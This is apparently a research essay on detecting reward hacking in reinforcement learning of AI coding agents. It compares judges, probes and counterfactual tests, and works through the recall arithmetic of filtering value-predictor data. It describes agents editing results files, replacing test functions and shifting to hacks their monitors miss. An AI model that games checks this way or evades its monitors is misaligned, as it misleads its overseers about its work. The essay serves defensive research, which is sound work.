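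A language-model judge reads an episode and scores it, and developers choose the score above which an episode is flagged. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, gave their judge a general description of reward hacking and of the grading process, but did not mention the flaw the agent could exploit. They aimed for a threshold that would flag about 5% of honest answers. A judge can recognize a cheat it has not been told about, but it relies heavily on what the agent writes about its own work. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports how well judges detected cheating in Terminal-Wrench, a dataset of command-line episodes in which agents cheated because their instructions asked them to. When judges could read those instructions, they caught 82% of the cheating episodes at a 5%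 false-positive rate. That share fell to 62% when the dataset's makers removed the instructions and rewrote the agent's references to them, and to 44% when they blanked out the agent's messages and left only its commands and their output.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal states of the agent's network. One of the probes by Jiang and colleagues scores every token the agent writes and averages the eight highest scores, so a single suspicious passage in a long program can be enough to flag it. It reuses states the agent has already computed and adds about 3 milliseconds, compared with about 36 for a prompted judge. Probes need labelled examples, and the source of these examples affects how well a probe works. Wong and colleagues trained one probe on deception and sycophancy from unrelated datasets, and it caught 51% of the hacks in their coding environment while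 flagging 9.6% of honest answers. Another probe, trained on hacks from earlier runs in the same environment, caught 92%.

Developers can also rerun or regrade a solution with the flaw removed. The solution is a hack if it earned its reward only because of the flaw. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) call this a counterfactual test in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* Some of their math problems contained the right answer disguised as a problem number, so they put in a wrong number and checked whether the model still solved the problem. In another setting the grader accepted any negative number, so they graded the answers again with a correct grader. The test is the most reliable of these methods because it doesn't depend on how the episode looks. However, developers must know the flaw, and if they do, they could often patch it. It is still useful for episodes they have already collected, and for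 checking other detectors.

To detect hacks that exploit flaws nobody knows about, the same researchers measure how much reasoning the agent needed. They cut off its written reasoning at several points, force an immediate answer, and record how early the answers start to earn reward. An agent that copies a leaked answer can usually give it almost at once. In one experiment on math problems, this method reached an F1 score (which combines recall with the share of flags that are right) of nearly 1, while a judge that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. On code, the method scored about 0.6 and the judge scored below 0.1.

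### How much recall deletion needs

The obvious way to use a detector is to delete every episode it flags. Deletion multiplies the odds of an exploit among the remaining episodes by $1-r$, where $r$ is recall. In the programming example, leaving the results file open gets a higher label than writing thorough tests once the exploit share passes 3/7, which is odds of 3 to 4. If the agent edits the open file in a share $p$ of episodes, the ranking is right only when

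$$(1-r)\,\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{3}{4}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r > 1 - \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If the agent edits the file half of the time, catching 25% of the exploits is enough. If the agent edits it 80% of the time, the detector must catch more than 81% of them, and if the agent edits it 99% of the time, more than 99%. At 99%, only 10 of every 1,000 episodes that start with an open file are honest, so the ranking reverses if the detector misses as few as 8 of the 990 exploits.

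The detector therefore has to improve as the agent cheats more. If the grader also fails a third of correct programs, the recall needed at an 80% exploit rate rises from 81% to 92%.

A detector has much less to do when it is combined with another way of separating the data. Suppose developers patch the flaw in half of the tasks and the agent works honestly in those. A mediocre detector that catches half of the remaining exploits then lowers the label for the open file from 0.58 to 0.475, which leaves more room for errors in the predictor.

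### Why deletion biases the labels

Deletion can give the wrong label even when the detector is perfect. Of 100 episodes that begin with weak tests, 30 end with a correct program that passes, 60 with a wrong program that passes, and 10 with a failure. If a perfect detector flags the 60 false passes and developers delete them, the predictor learns from 30 passes and 10 failures, so the label for weak tests is 0.75. That is higher than the 0.60 label for thorough tests, although only 30% of the programs were correct. A detector that misses some false passes gives a label between 0.75 and 0.90, so deletion ranks weak tests above thorough tests at any level of recall.

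The 60 deleted episodes were failures that looked like successes. Deleting them removes most of the failures and none of the real successes. In general, if a share $s$ of episodes succeeds honestly and a share $e$ contains an exploit, perfect deletion gives the label

$$\frac{s}{1-e}$$

instead of $s$. The predictor learns how often the agent succeeds in the episodes where it didn't cheat. That is a good estimate of its honest ability only if cheating is unrelated to how the honest attempt would have gone.

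The calculation for the open file assumed that cheating was unrelated to whether the agent could write a correct program, since honest episodes passed 30% of the time however often the agent cheated. Suppose instead that the agent cheats only when it is stuck. It always tries to write a correct program, succeeds 30% of the time, and edits the results file in six out of seven of the remaining episodes. Out of 100 episodes, deleting every hacked one again leaves 30 passes and 10 failures, so the open file gets a label of 0.75.

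Some evidence suggests that agents cheat mainly where honest work fails. Wong and colleagues trained a small model on LeetCode programming problems in an environment with a flaw that let the model replace the function that runs the tests. Without a detector, the model learned to hack in all ten runs on hard problems. On an easier set, it learned to hack in only six of ten runs and started about 70 steps later on average. If this pattern holds, deleting hacked episodes would remove data mostly from hard tasks, where the predictor most needs examples.

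They also used perfect labels to exclude every hack from the agent's training updates, and hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. They counted an episode as a hack only if the agent replaced the test function and its program was wrong. Episodes with a replaced function and a correct program stayed in and earned full reward, so replacing the function could still gain credit. Failed attempts to cheat also stayed in. This experiment trained the agent directly, without a value predictor, but a predictor fitted on those episodes would have had the same one-sided evidence about replacing the function.

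Deletion works better for demonstrations, which the agent copies. When Khalifa and colleagues removed all the hacks from their fine-tuning data for the arithmetic puzzle, cheating stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. Deleting the hacks couldn't distort the success rate, because every demonstration was already a success. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, similarly filtered out suspected hacks, but with an imperfect detector. It groups answers by the change to the model's weights that would make each answer more likely, and a strong language model then inspects a few answers from each group.

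In one experiment, researchers filtered the rewarded answers of a model that had begun to copy leaked answers to math problems. Of the answers that survived, 88% passed the counterfactual test, so about 12% were exploits. Fine-tuning on the surviving answers raised the share of problems the model solved honestly from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 48.4% for a model trained without the leaks. On code, fine-tuning on answers chosen by a weaker filter or at random left the model worse than before.

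### Counting flagged episodes as failures

Developers can avoid the bias by keeping the flagged episodes and setting their reward to zero. After weak tests, 30 of 100 episodes then count as successes, so the label is correctly 0.30.

This also greatly reduces the recall that the detector needs. A deleted exploit only stops raising the average, whereas one that counts as a failure lowers it. If the agent edits the open file in a share $p$ of episodes, the label becomes

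$$p\,(1-r) + 0.3\,(1-p),$$

and the ranking is right as long as this is below 0.60.

| First action | Recall needed if developers delete flagged episodes | Recall needed if they count them as failures |
|---|---|---|
| File left open, agent edits it in 50% of episodes | 25% | 10% |
| File left open, agent edits it in 80% | 81% | 33% |
| File left open, agent edits it in 90% | 92% | 37% |
| File left open, agent edits it in 99% | 99% | 40% |
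| Weak tests | no recall is enough | 50% |

A recall of 40% is enough no matter how often the agent edits the file. The row for weak tests assumes that the detector flags wrong programs that pass, but a detector that looks for signs of cheating may miss honest mistakes.

Labeling flagged episodes zero can be too harsh. The label for leaving the results file open can drop to 0.06, as it can with a grader that ignores the file, although honest work from that point would succeed 30% of the time. Some flagged episodes also contain correct programs, such as those in which Wong and colleagues' agent replaced the test function unnecessarily. The most accurate solution is to regrade the flagged episodes with a grader that lacks the flaw, or to have a person review them. This takes less work than regrading everything, and developers can still use zero where they have no better grader.

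A label of zero can also be too lenient, because it makes cheating no worse than failing honestly. The detector will miss some exploits, so the average label for cheating stays above zero, and an agent that expects to fail still gains by cheating. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained agents on the measured reward minus a multiple of the detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1. With a multiplier of 1, an exploit with a detector score of 0.9 still earned 0.1, more than an honest failure earned. In those runs, about 30% of passing solutions were cheats, compared with about 82% without a penalty. With multipliers of 2 and 10, the share was between 1% and 5%.

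Labels below zero would have the same effect on a value predictor, but its output would no longer estimate the intended reward.

### False positives

A detector also flags some honest episodes, and counting these as failures lowers the value of honest actions that look like exploits. Suppose the agent is told to update an outdated test file, and doing so leads to a correct program 70% of the time. If the detector flags 40% of these episodes as tampering, counting them as failures lowers the action's label from 0.70 to 0.42. The agent will then prefer to leave the file alone and write thorough tests, an action with a label of 0.60.

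When the detector has false positives, deleting flagged episodes distorts the label less than counting them as failures. If the detector flags successes and failures at the same rate, deletion leaves the label at 0.70. If developers run the detector only on episodes that passed, deletion leaves 42 passes and 30 failures out of every 100 episodes, a label of 0.58. Counting flagged episodes as failures distorts the label less when the detector misses exploits. Developers who have the resources to regrade flagged episodes don't have to choose between the two methods.

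A false-positive rate of 40% is plausible. The probe that Wong and colleagues trained on unrelated data caught only 51% of hacks at its usual threshold. With a lower threshold it caught 88%, but it also flagged 39.7% of honest answers.

### How accurate detectors are now

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) converted eleven public datasets related to reward hacking into a common format with 92,761 rows. Most rows are multiple-choice questions that probe for behaviours such as sycophancy. The main test used 5,021 free-form responses from six of the datasets, about half of them hacks. Six language models read each response and its task, without being told where the response came from, and estimated the probability that it was a hack.

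The best of the six detectors, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 96.2%, meaning it scored a random hack above a random clean response 96.2% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had an AUROC of 96.0%. When it flagged every response it scored at 50% or more, it classified 93.4% of responses correctly and flagged 2.2% of the clean ones. About half of the responses were hacks, so these figures imply that it caught about 89% of the hacks. GPT-5 Nano had an AUROC of 81.7% and flagged 35.3% of the clean responses. All six are fairly inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better.

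Even a false-positive rate of 2.2% matters when exploits are rare. At the 0.1% exploit rate in the Accio Team's audit, 100,000 episodes would contain 100 exploits. A detector as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would flag about 90 of them, along with about 2,200 honest episodes. Counting every flagged episode as a failure would mostly penalize honest work, but regrading about 2,300 episodes is manageable.

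#### Episodes with tools

The overall figures don't show a weakness that matters for agents. On MALT and TRACE, the two datasets with long episodes in which a model uses tools over many turns, the four strongest detectors with complete results had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other four datasets. This implies a recall of roughly 66 to 70% for the two best. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in length, format and kinds of hack, so tool use may not be the cause.

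Such a detector would miss too many hacks for deletion to work in the programming example. If its recall is 68% and the agent edits the open file 80% of the time, deleting the flagged episodes leaves the file with a label of 0.69. Counting them as failures instead gives 0.32, which is safely below the label for thorough tests.

The detectors' accuracy also varied with the kind of exploit. The four strongest detectors classified 98 to 100% of reward-tampering examples correctly, but all 334 of these examples came from Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle. They classified only 54 to 72% of examples correctly when the agent interfered with its environment in other ways, such as by changing a timeout, although there were at most 43 such examples.

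#### Unfamiliar kinds of data

To test transfer to new data, Quan and colleagues held out each of the six datasets in turn, training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the other five and testing it on the one held out. Although training raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895, AUROC rose from 0.745 to 0.984 on one dataset and fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on another. Training also made the model much more confident in some of its mistakes, which is a problem for developers who rely on a fixed threshold.

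Detection did not transfer between the two formats. A model trained on the multiple-choice questions scored 0.999 on new questions of that type but 0.492 on free-form responses, no better than guessing. A detector that is nearly perfect on the exploits developers already know may therefore be useless on a different kind of episode. Developers should decide whether deletion is safe by measuring the detector's recall on a source they kept out of its training.

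Some detectors do better on a narrower task. Jiang and colleagues combined probes with features of the final files and caught 99% of cheating attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. They trained the detector on 133,009 labelled episodes and tested it on new problems, but the agent, the prompts and the ways of cheating were the same as in training. In the Terminal-Wrench study, Belenky and colleagues trained a small network on a laptop for 15 hours. On new tasks, it caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate, while a far more expensive judge caught 71%. It relied on the agent's written messages even more than the judges did, and a version trained only on commands and output caught 23%.

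The judges that Wong and colleagues tested in the coding environment caught 67 to 87% of hacks by agents that had not trained against those judges. They also built a medical chat environment, where the hack was to agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and their main judge caught only 14% of these responses. If a judge caught only 14% of hacks in the programming example, the open results file would still get a higher label than thorough tests, whether developers deleted the flagged episodes or counted them as failures.

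## Why undetected hacks still leak

A detector's recall is an average over the exploits in a test set, and it doesn't show which ones the detector misses. A value predictor gives each action its own label, so an exploit that the detector always misses keeps its full credit even when recall is high.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose the programming agent can leave either the results file or the script that runs the tests open to editing. It cheats in 80% of episodes with either file open, so both choices have a label of 0.86. If the developers then count flagged episodes as failures, and their detector catches half of all the exploits, the new labels depend on which half it catches.

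| What the detector catches | Recall over all exploits | Results file left open | Test script left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| A random half of the exploits | 50% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Every edit to the results file, no edit to the script | 50% | 0.06 | 0.86 |

Thorough tests have a label of 0.60 and rank first if the detector's misses are random. But if the detector overlooks the script, the agent gains 0.26 by leaving the script open. Deleting flagged episodes doesn't help in that case, because the detector flags none of the episodes in which the agent edits the script.

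The average recall can be much higher than 50% without changing this. If the agent edits the results file nine times as often as the script, the same detector has a recall of 90%, but the label for leaving the script open is still 0.86.

Random errors do less damage because they affect every action alike. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong results that the grader and detector together accept, and $\rho^-$ the share of correct results that they reject. If these rates are the same whatever the agent did, an action that leads to correct work in a share $s$ of episodes gets the label

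$$L = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,s.$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, gives an error model in which $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong work that passes and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct work that fails. If these rates are 20% and 10% for every action, thorough tests get an average label of 0.62, and an action that leads to correct work 30% of the time gets 0.41. The errors shrink the gap between them from 0.30 to 0.21, but the order stays the same as long as $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$ is positive. When errors follow a pattern, each action has its own $\rho^+$. After weak tests, 60 of the 70 wrong programs pass, so $\rho^+$ is 0.86 and the average label is 0.90. After thorough tests, $\rho^+$ is zero. A value predictor learns these averages, so the calculation needs no evidence from trained agents.

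Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the same distinction on agents in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers and planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final performance. But in other studies that Gupta and Joshi review, random errors lowered final accuracy when the training budget was fixed.

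Errors that followed a pattern could do much more harm. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and still did the arithmetic. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% under the clean checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote code, made up its output, and got 0.6% of answers right. The damage depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start of training and whether it tended to go with correct answers.

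A checker's error rate before training was a poor guide to the outcome. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether above or below it. Egashira and colleagues then halved this range by making the checker accept wrong answers on only one side. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because the errors pushed them steadily in one direction.

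Real detectors seem to make patterned errors. Quan and colleagues found that detectors' accuracy varied widely with the type of exploit. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), the best model, GPT-5.2, detected only 45% of hacks when it judged each episode on its own, and some categories were harder to detect than others. Gupta and Joshi report that a detector was more accurate overall on synthetic coding hacks when it had ten episodes to compare, but that it still did badly on hacks that depend on the meaning of the code.

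Errors also depend on which model did the hacking. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), which introduced the command-line episodes used by Belenky and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored episodes stripped of everything the agents wrote about their work. Hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.88, and GPT-5.4's own hacks were the easiest. Recall measured on one model's hacks may therefore overstate recall on another's.

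Using several detectors has limited benefit because they tend to miss the same episodes. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that nine leading language-model judges together provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

### How little contamination is enough

In the arithmetic puzzle of Khalifa and colleagues, exploits made up 1.2% of the demonstrations, fewer than 200, and were enough to make two models cheat. Both began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their honest performance collapsed. Gupta and Joshi count these two among six models that had not learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The other four cheated little or not at all, so contamination at this level does not always cause much cheating.

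To vary the share of exploits without changing the amount of data, Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5, 10 or 20% were exploits. All three models cheated earlier when the share was higher. Llama-3.2-3B, which had cheated in fewer than 20% of episodes after the original fine-tuning, reached about 80% at all three shares. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% when 5% of its demonstrations were exploits and around half at the higher shares.

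The demonstrations may also have taught a particular way of cheating. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the check, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle into one it could solve. The exploits that remain after filtering are the ones the detector cannot recognize, so if an agent copies the kind of cheating it sees, it will learn cheating that the same detector will also miss later.

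In one respect, a few undetected hacks left in the training data affect a value predictor less than a model that copies behaviour, because the predictor averages outcomes. If 1.2% of the episodes that follow leaving the results file open contain an exploit, the label rises only from 0.30 to 0.31. In the puzzle, reinforcement learning amplified the cheating because every successful exploit earned full reward, but a label of 0.31 gives the agent no reason to leave the file open.

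The problem returns if the 1.2% is an average over all episodes and the exploits are concentrated in those where the file was left open, because the label for leaving it open depends only on the share of exploits that follow that action.

It takes even less contamination for the predictor to overvalue the exploiting step itself. Every unflagged episode in which the agent edits the results file ends in success, so if developers delete the flagged ones, the label for the edit is 1 however few episodes remain. A neural network may not learn much from a handful of episodes among thousands. The two models that Khalifa and colleagues trained to cheat learned a pattern from fewer than 200 examples, but they were learning to imitate it over several passes through the data, and a predictor might need more or fewer.

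### Honest outcomes with traces of hacking

A detector that flags every exploit still leaves training data in which the agent considered cheating and then did honest work. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tests whether such episodes can teach a model to cheat.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. A system prompt told it to do so if necessary, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. The researchers used a language-model judge to remove the cheating answers. The final set had only 146 answers, so they could check many by hand, and they removed two or three cheating answers that the judge had missed. They then fine-tuned the model on the honest answers, replacing the original system prompt with a neutral one.

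After fine-tuning on honest answers with a neutral prompt, the model cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind than it had before. When fine-tuning kept the original prompt, cheating fell, as one would expect. With the neutral prompt, the model learned to think about passing the tests when nobody had asked it to. In the honest answers, half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong.

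The content of the reasoning may not explain the whole effect, because models can pick up traits from data written by a model of the same origin, even when the data seems unrelated to those traits. To check, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot before the training. All of the models still cheated more than when they were fine-tuned with the original prompt, so at least some of the effect carries over between models.

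The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today, and they observed it only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They had not tried the most direct test of their explanation, which would be to train on the answers without the reasoning. If developers collect fitting data with a prompt that encourages exploits, for example so that a detector has hacks to learn from, they should still be careful about reusing the honest episodes as demonstrations for the agent.

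The implications for a value predictor are less clear, because it doesn't imitate reasoning but may score it. If developers treat each passage of reasoning as an action, a passage about special-casing the tests gets the reward of its episode. Deleting the flagged episodes removes the cases in which that reasoning led to cheating. The predictor then learns only from the cases where the reasoning ended well and may overrate it, which is the same bias that deletion creates for weak tests. Keeping the flagged episodes with a reward of zero would give the predictor examples of both outcomes. This is an inference from how labels work, since Azarbal and colleagues did not train a predictor.

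### Agents move towards what detectors miss

The analysis so far applies to data with a fixed set of exploits. During training, however, an agent does more of whatever still earns reward, so the share of exploits that the detector misses can grow even if the detector stays the same.

Ward and colleagues studied this in six toy environments with a very small language model, SmolLM2-135M. In each, they wrote a monitor that detected some kinds of hack and never detected others. In one environment, the model answered simple questions and earned a small bonus for each of four unnecessary words it used. The monitor recognized three of those words. The researchers either penalized the flagged answers or removed them from training. Both methods nearly eliminated the detectable hacks, but the models still cheated at high rates, almost always in ways the monitor could not detect.

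The same pattern appeared with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on the arithmetic puzzle. At the start, the model cheated in 4.7% of its answers. The monitor could recognize only one kind of cheating, which appeared in 2.0% of answers, so its recall was about 43%. After training with a penalty on flagged answers, the model never used that kind, but it used one the monitor could not detect in about 26% of answers, so recall fell to zero. A developer who saw only the monitor's output would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

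Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and monitors in which penalties have this effect, so the results don't show how common it is. Their monitors were also simple rules with clear blind spots.

One method avoids the problem by leaving the reward alone and confining what the model learns from flagged hacks to a removable part of the network. A flagged hack earns as much reward as an unflagged one, so training does not favor hacks that the monitor misses. On the puzzle, undetectable hacks did not become more common during training, and after removal the model cheated in about 1.6% of its answers. In principle, developers could fit a value predictor in the same way, using flagged episodes to update a part of the network that is later removed. This would work only if removing that part also lowered the predictor's scores for the setups of undetected hacks, which is a further assumption.

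#### Random misses without adaptation

In another experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded episodes of coding work with tools, half of which contained hacks. Because the model was imitating fixed data, it couldn't influence which hacks appeared. The researchers marked a random 20% of the hacking episodes as detected and removed them. About 44% of the remaining episodes still contained hacks, which matches the formula for the exploit share.

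On 99 new tasks with exploitable graders and no prompt encouraging cheating, almost every method produced a model that cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. The two exceptions were training on everything and removing the detected 20%. Since the misses were random, the leak after removal came from low recall alone. Each method had only one training run, so small differences between the methods mean little.

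The same figures would be just enough to mislead a value predictor in the programming example. With an exploit share of 44%, leaving the results file open gets a label of 0.61, slightly above the 0.60 for thorough tests. Counting the detected 20% as failures would lower the 0.61 to 0.55.

#### Simulated and real monitors

Wong and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in their coding environment. They built artificial monitors by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels, and compared these with real monitors, both activation probes and language-model judges. They penalized the answers each monitor flagged. The artificial monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both in how often the agent learned to cheat and in how well it solved problems honestly.

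The researchers explain the result for the 90% monitor through expected reward. When cheating began to spread, the agent was solving about 35% of problems honestly. At that rate, an honest attempt had an average reward of about 1.25 after allowing for false alarms, compared with 0.8 for a hack. The monitor's errors also had no pattern that the agent could exploit by hacking differently. For the monitor that was right 70% of the time, the same calculation gives 1.4 for a hack and only 0.65 for an honest attempt. That monitor should have been a poor deterrent, so its result mainly shows how weak the real monitors were.

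A monitor's accuracy before training did not predict how much accuracy it would lose during training. Four language-model judges scored about the same on a fixed test set, but the more capable ones generally lost less. The agent solved 19.4% of problems honestly after training against the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, and 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B, the judge used in most of the experiments. In another environment, where the agent wrote biographies and could get more reward by inventing facts, a probe caught 68% of the hacks in the data used to build it but only about 30% of those that emerged in training.

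Replacing the detector during training may not solve the problem. When the agent trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy on the hacks fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%. Wong and colleagues suggest that their judges or prompts may have been too weak. If the result holds more widely, developers who penalize the agent with one detector and filter the predictor's data with another will still miss many of the same hacks.

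Removing flagged answers from training, instead of penalizing them, put less pressure on the agent to evade the monitor. When the monitor was a probe, the researchers no longer saw the agent's internal states shift in ways that lowered the probe's scores, but the agent still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. When the monitor was a judge, removing flagged answers worked no better than penalizing them.

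Detectors can also get worse when no model is trained against them. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that works without a reference answer. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. Nobody trained those models against the grader, so it probably rejected fewer wrong answers because they had become more convincing.

### From trained agents to value predictors

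Most of these experiments trained agents directly on a measured reward or on demonstrations. With a value predictor, the detector acts one step earlier, by determining the labels the predictor learns from. The agent then responds to the predictor's scores.

An exploit that the detector misses keeps its reward in the labels, whatever kind of model learns from the data. It is less certain that the predictor will learn which exploits the detector misses. It has to tell the open script from the open results file to predict a label of 0.86 for the first and 0.06 for the second. If both exploits begin with the same action, such as leaving the whole folder open, the exploits that the detector catches partly offset the ones it misses. That action gets a label of about 0.46 when the two exploits are equally common.

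The closest evidence on this point comes from Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained reward models for simulated robots on pairs of short clips, with the better clip in each pair labelled, and the robots then learned from the models' scores. They made 10 to 40% of the labels wrong, either at random or in ways that depended on the clips, such as mixing up clips that looked alike.

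They also tested a leading method for finding and discarding wrong labels. In some settings it did much worse when the errors depended on the clips than when they were random, and in most settings it did worse than methods that didn't filter the labels. For one robot, however, errors tied to how forcefully it moved were easier to find than random ones. These reward models learned from comparisons rather than the outcomes of whole episodes, but the results show that training labels can be hard to clean when the errors follow features of the data.

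The last step, in which the agent moves towards what the detector misses, is a plausible inference for value predictors. Compared with thorough tests, the agent in the example loses 0.54 by leaving the results file open and gains 0.26 by leaving the script open. The agents that Ward and colleagues trained with penalties faced a similar choice and took the option that was not penalised. The change might come faster with a predictor, because it rewards the setup action even in episodes where the agent then works honestly.

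Later labels depend on whether developers refit the predictor. If they fit it once and freeze it, the agent's new behavior cannot affect the labels. If they refit it on the agent's latest episodes, those episodes contain more of the missed exploit and less of the one the detector catches, so the detector's overall recall falls. Any action that leads to the missed exploit more often than before then gets a higher label, including actions that were harmless in the first round.

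A recall figure from before training can therefore be badly out of date by the second round. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's errors on the agent's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. For a value predictor, developers would need to repeat this at every refit and measure recall separately for each kind of exploit. They can measure recall only for exploits they know about, so they would also have to review some unflagged episodes by hand, especially successful ones that follow the actions with the highest labels.

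## Scoring an agent that has moved away from the fitting data

If developers freeze a value predictor, the agent's new exploits can't enter its labels. But as the agent keeps changing, the predictor scores situations and actions that were rare in its fitting data or missing from it, and it can then reward an exploit even if its labels were perfect.

### Wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs

Let $\hat V(s,a)$ be the predictor's score for an action, and let $Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)$ be the intended reward that follows if the agent continues honestly. Let $L(s,a)$ be the average label that the action would get if the fitting data contained it many times. The predictor's error is the sum of two parts:

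$$\hat V - Q^{\text{int}} = \underbrace{(L - Q^{\text{int}})}_{\text{label error}} + \underbrace{(\hat V - L)}_{\text{prediction error}}.$$

Separation reduces the label error by keeping exploits out of the fitting data. But it can leave very little data on the actions that led to those exploits, so the prediction error for those actions can grow.

Suppose the programming agent leaves the results file open in 200 of 1,000 episodes and edits it in 192 of those. A perfect hack detector flags all 192, and developers delete them. The other 8 episodes with an open file are honest, so their labels are correct. But they make up only 1% of the 808 remaining episodes, while the agent leaves the file open in 20% of the episodes it produces. If the predictor gave every episode with an open file a score of 1 instead of 0.30, its mean squared error on the fitting data would rise by only 0.005. Developers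 who tested it on more episodes filtered the same way would probably not notice.

Counting the 192 flagged episodes as failures avoids this problem because they stay in the data. Patching the grader to ignore the results file also avoids it. Locking the file makes the problem worse because no fitting episode then contains an open file.

### How large the prediction error can get

The size of the problem depends on how much more often the agent visits a situation than the fitting data did. Let $C$ be the largest such ratio over all situations and actions. Then

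$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[(\hat V-L)^2\big] \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{fit}}\big[(\hat V-L)^2\big].$$

The left side of the bound averages over what the agent does now, and the right side averages over the fitting data. Liu and colleagues use this bound in *From Outcomes to Steps* to relate a predictor's overall error to its error after one particular action.

If the mean squared error is 0.01 on the fitting data and the agent visits some situations 20 times as often as they occur in that data, the mean squared error on the agent's episodes can reach 0.20. The root mean squared error can then rise from 0.1 to about 0.45. This worst case occurs when all the error is in the situations the agent now prefers. For example, if a twentieth of the data has a squared error of 0.20 and the rest has none, the average is 0.01 on the data but 0.20 for an agent that visits only that twentieth.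 If the error is spread evenly, it doesn't grow.

If each score is wrong by at most $e$, two actions keep their order when their true values differ by more than $2e$. In the example, thorough tests are worth 0.30 more than an open file, so errors below 0.15 can't change their order. When the typical error is 0.1, most errors are within that limit, but a typical error of 0.45 is far outside it.

If the fitting data never contains something the agent does, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the standard result for learning from a fixed dataset. If the data covers everything the best policy does, a learner with enough of it can get as close to that policy as desired, but if the ratio is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a result better than the policy that gathered the data. A neural network still gives a score,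 and it may overrate an exploit missing from its fitting data because the exploit shares features with successful work.

Applied literally, the bound is useless for language-model agents because almost no two coding episodes are identical, so almost every new situation has an infinite ratio. The bound is informative only if developers group situations that the predictor treats alike, such as all episodes with an open results file. Nobody knows these groups exactly, so $C$ is more useful for deciding what to check than as a number to compute.

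Many methods train a predictor partly on its own predictions for the next situation, a source of error that labels from realized outcomes avoid. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) describes how this kind of training can amplify errors as they pass backwards through an episode when the data comes from a different policy.

### Choosing the best score picks out errors

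Training pushes the agent towards actions with high scores, and an action can score highly either because it is good or because the predictor overrates it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overrating of the best-scored of $K$ candidates:

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the candidates, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 candidates, $\kappa_K$ is about 1.77. If the candidates are equally good and the predictor makes independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner is overrated by about 0.18.

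That overrating does no harm by itself, since any other choice would have been just as good. If the true values of the candidates also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner scores about 0.25 above the average candidate, and half of that lead is real, so the agent still improves.

The harm comes when the predictor's errors are larger for unfamiliar actions. Suppose the agent can choose from eight familiar actions, each worth 0.60, and eight unfamiliar ones, each worth 0.30. The predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.03 on the familiar actions and 0.3 on the unfamiliar ones. The highest score will be around 0.64 among the familiar actions and around 0.73 among the unfamiliar ones. The agent will choose an unfamiliar action about two times out of three, even though it is worth half as much.

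*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the average error doesn't reveal this danger. A model fits a straight line to the outcomes of randomly assigned treatments with strengths between 0 and 1. It recommends the strongest treatment, whose true benefit is zero. The model's error on the historical data can be arbitrarily small while its error on the recommended treatment is arbitrarily large. Fitting the model on one sample and evaluating it on another doesn't help, so cross-fitting would not protect a value predictor from this error.

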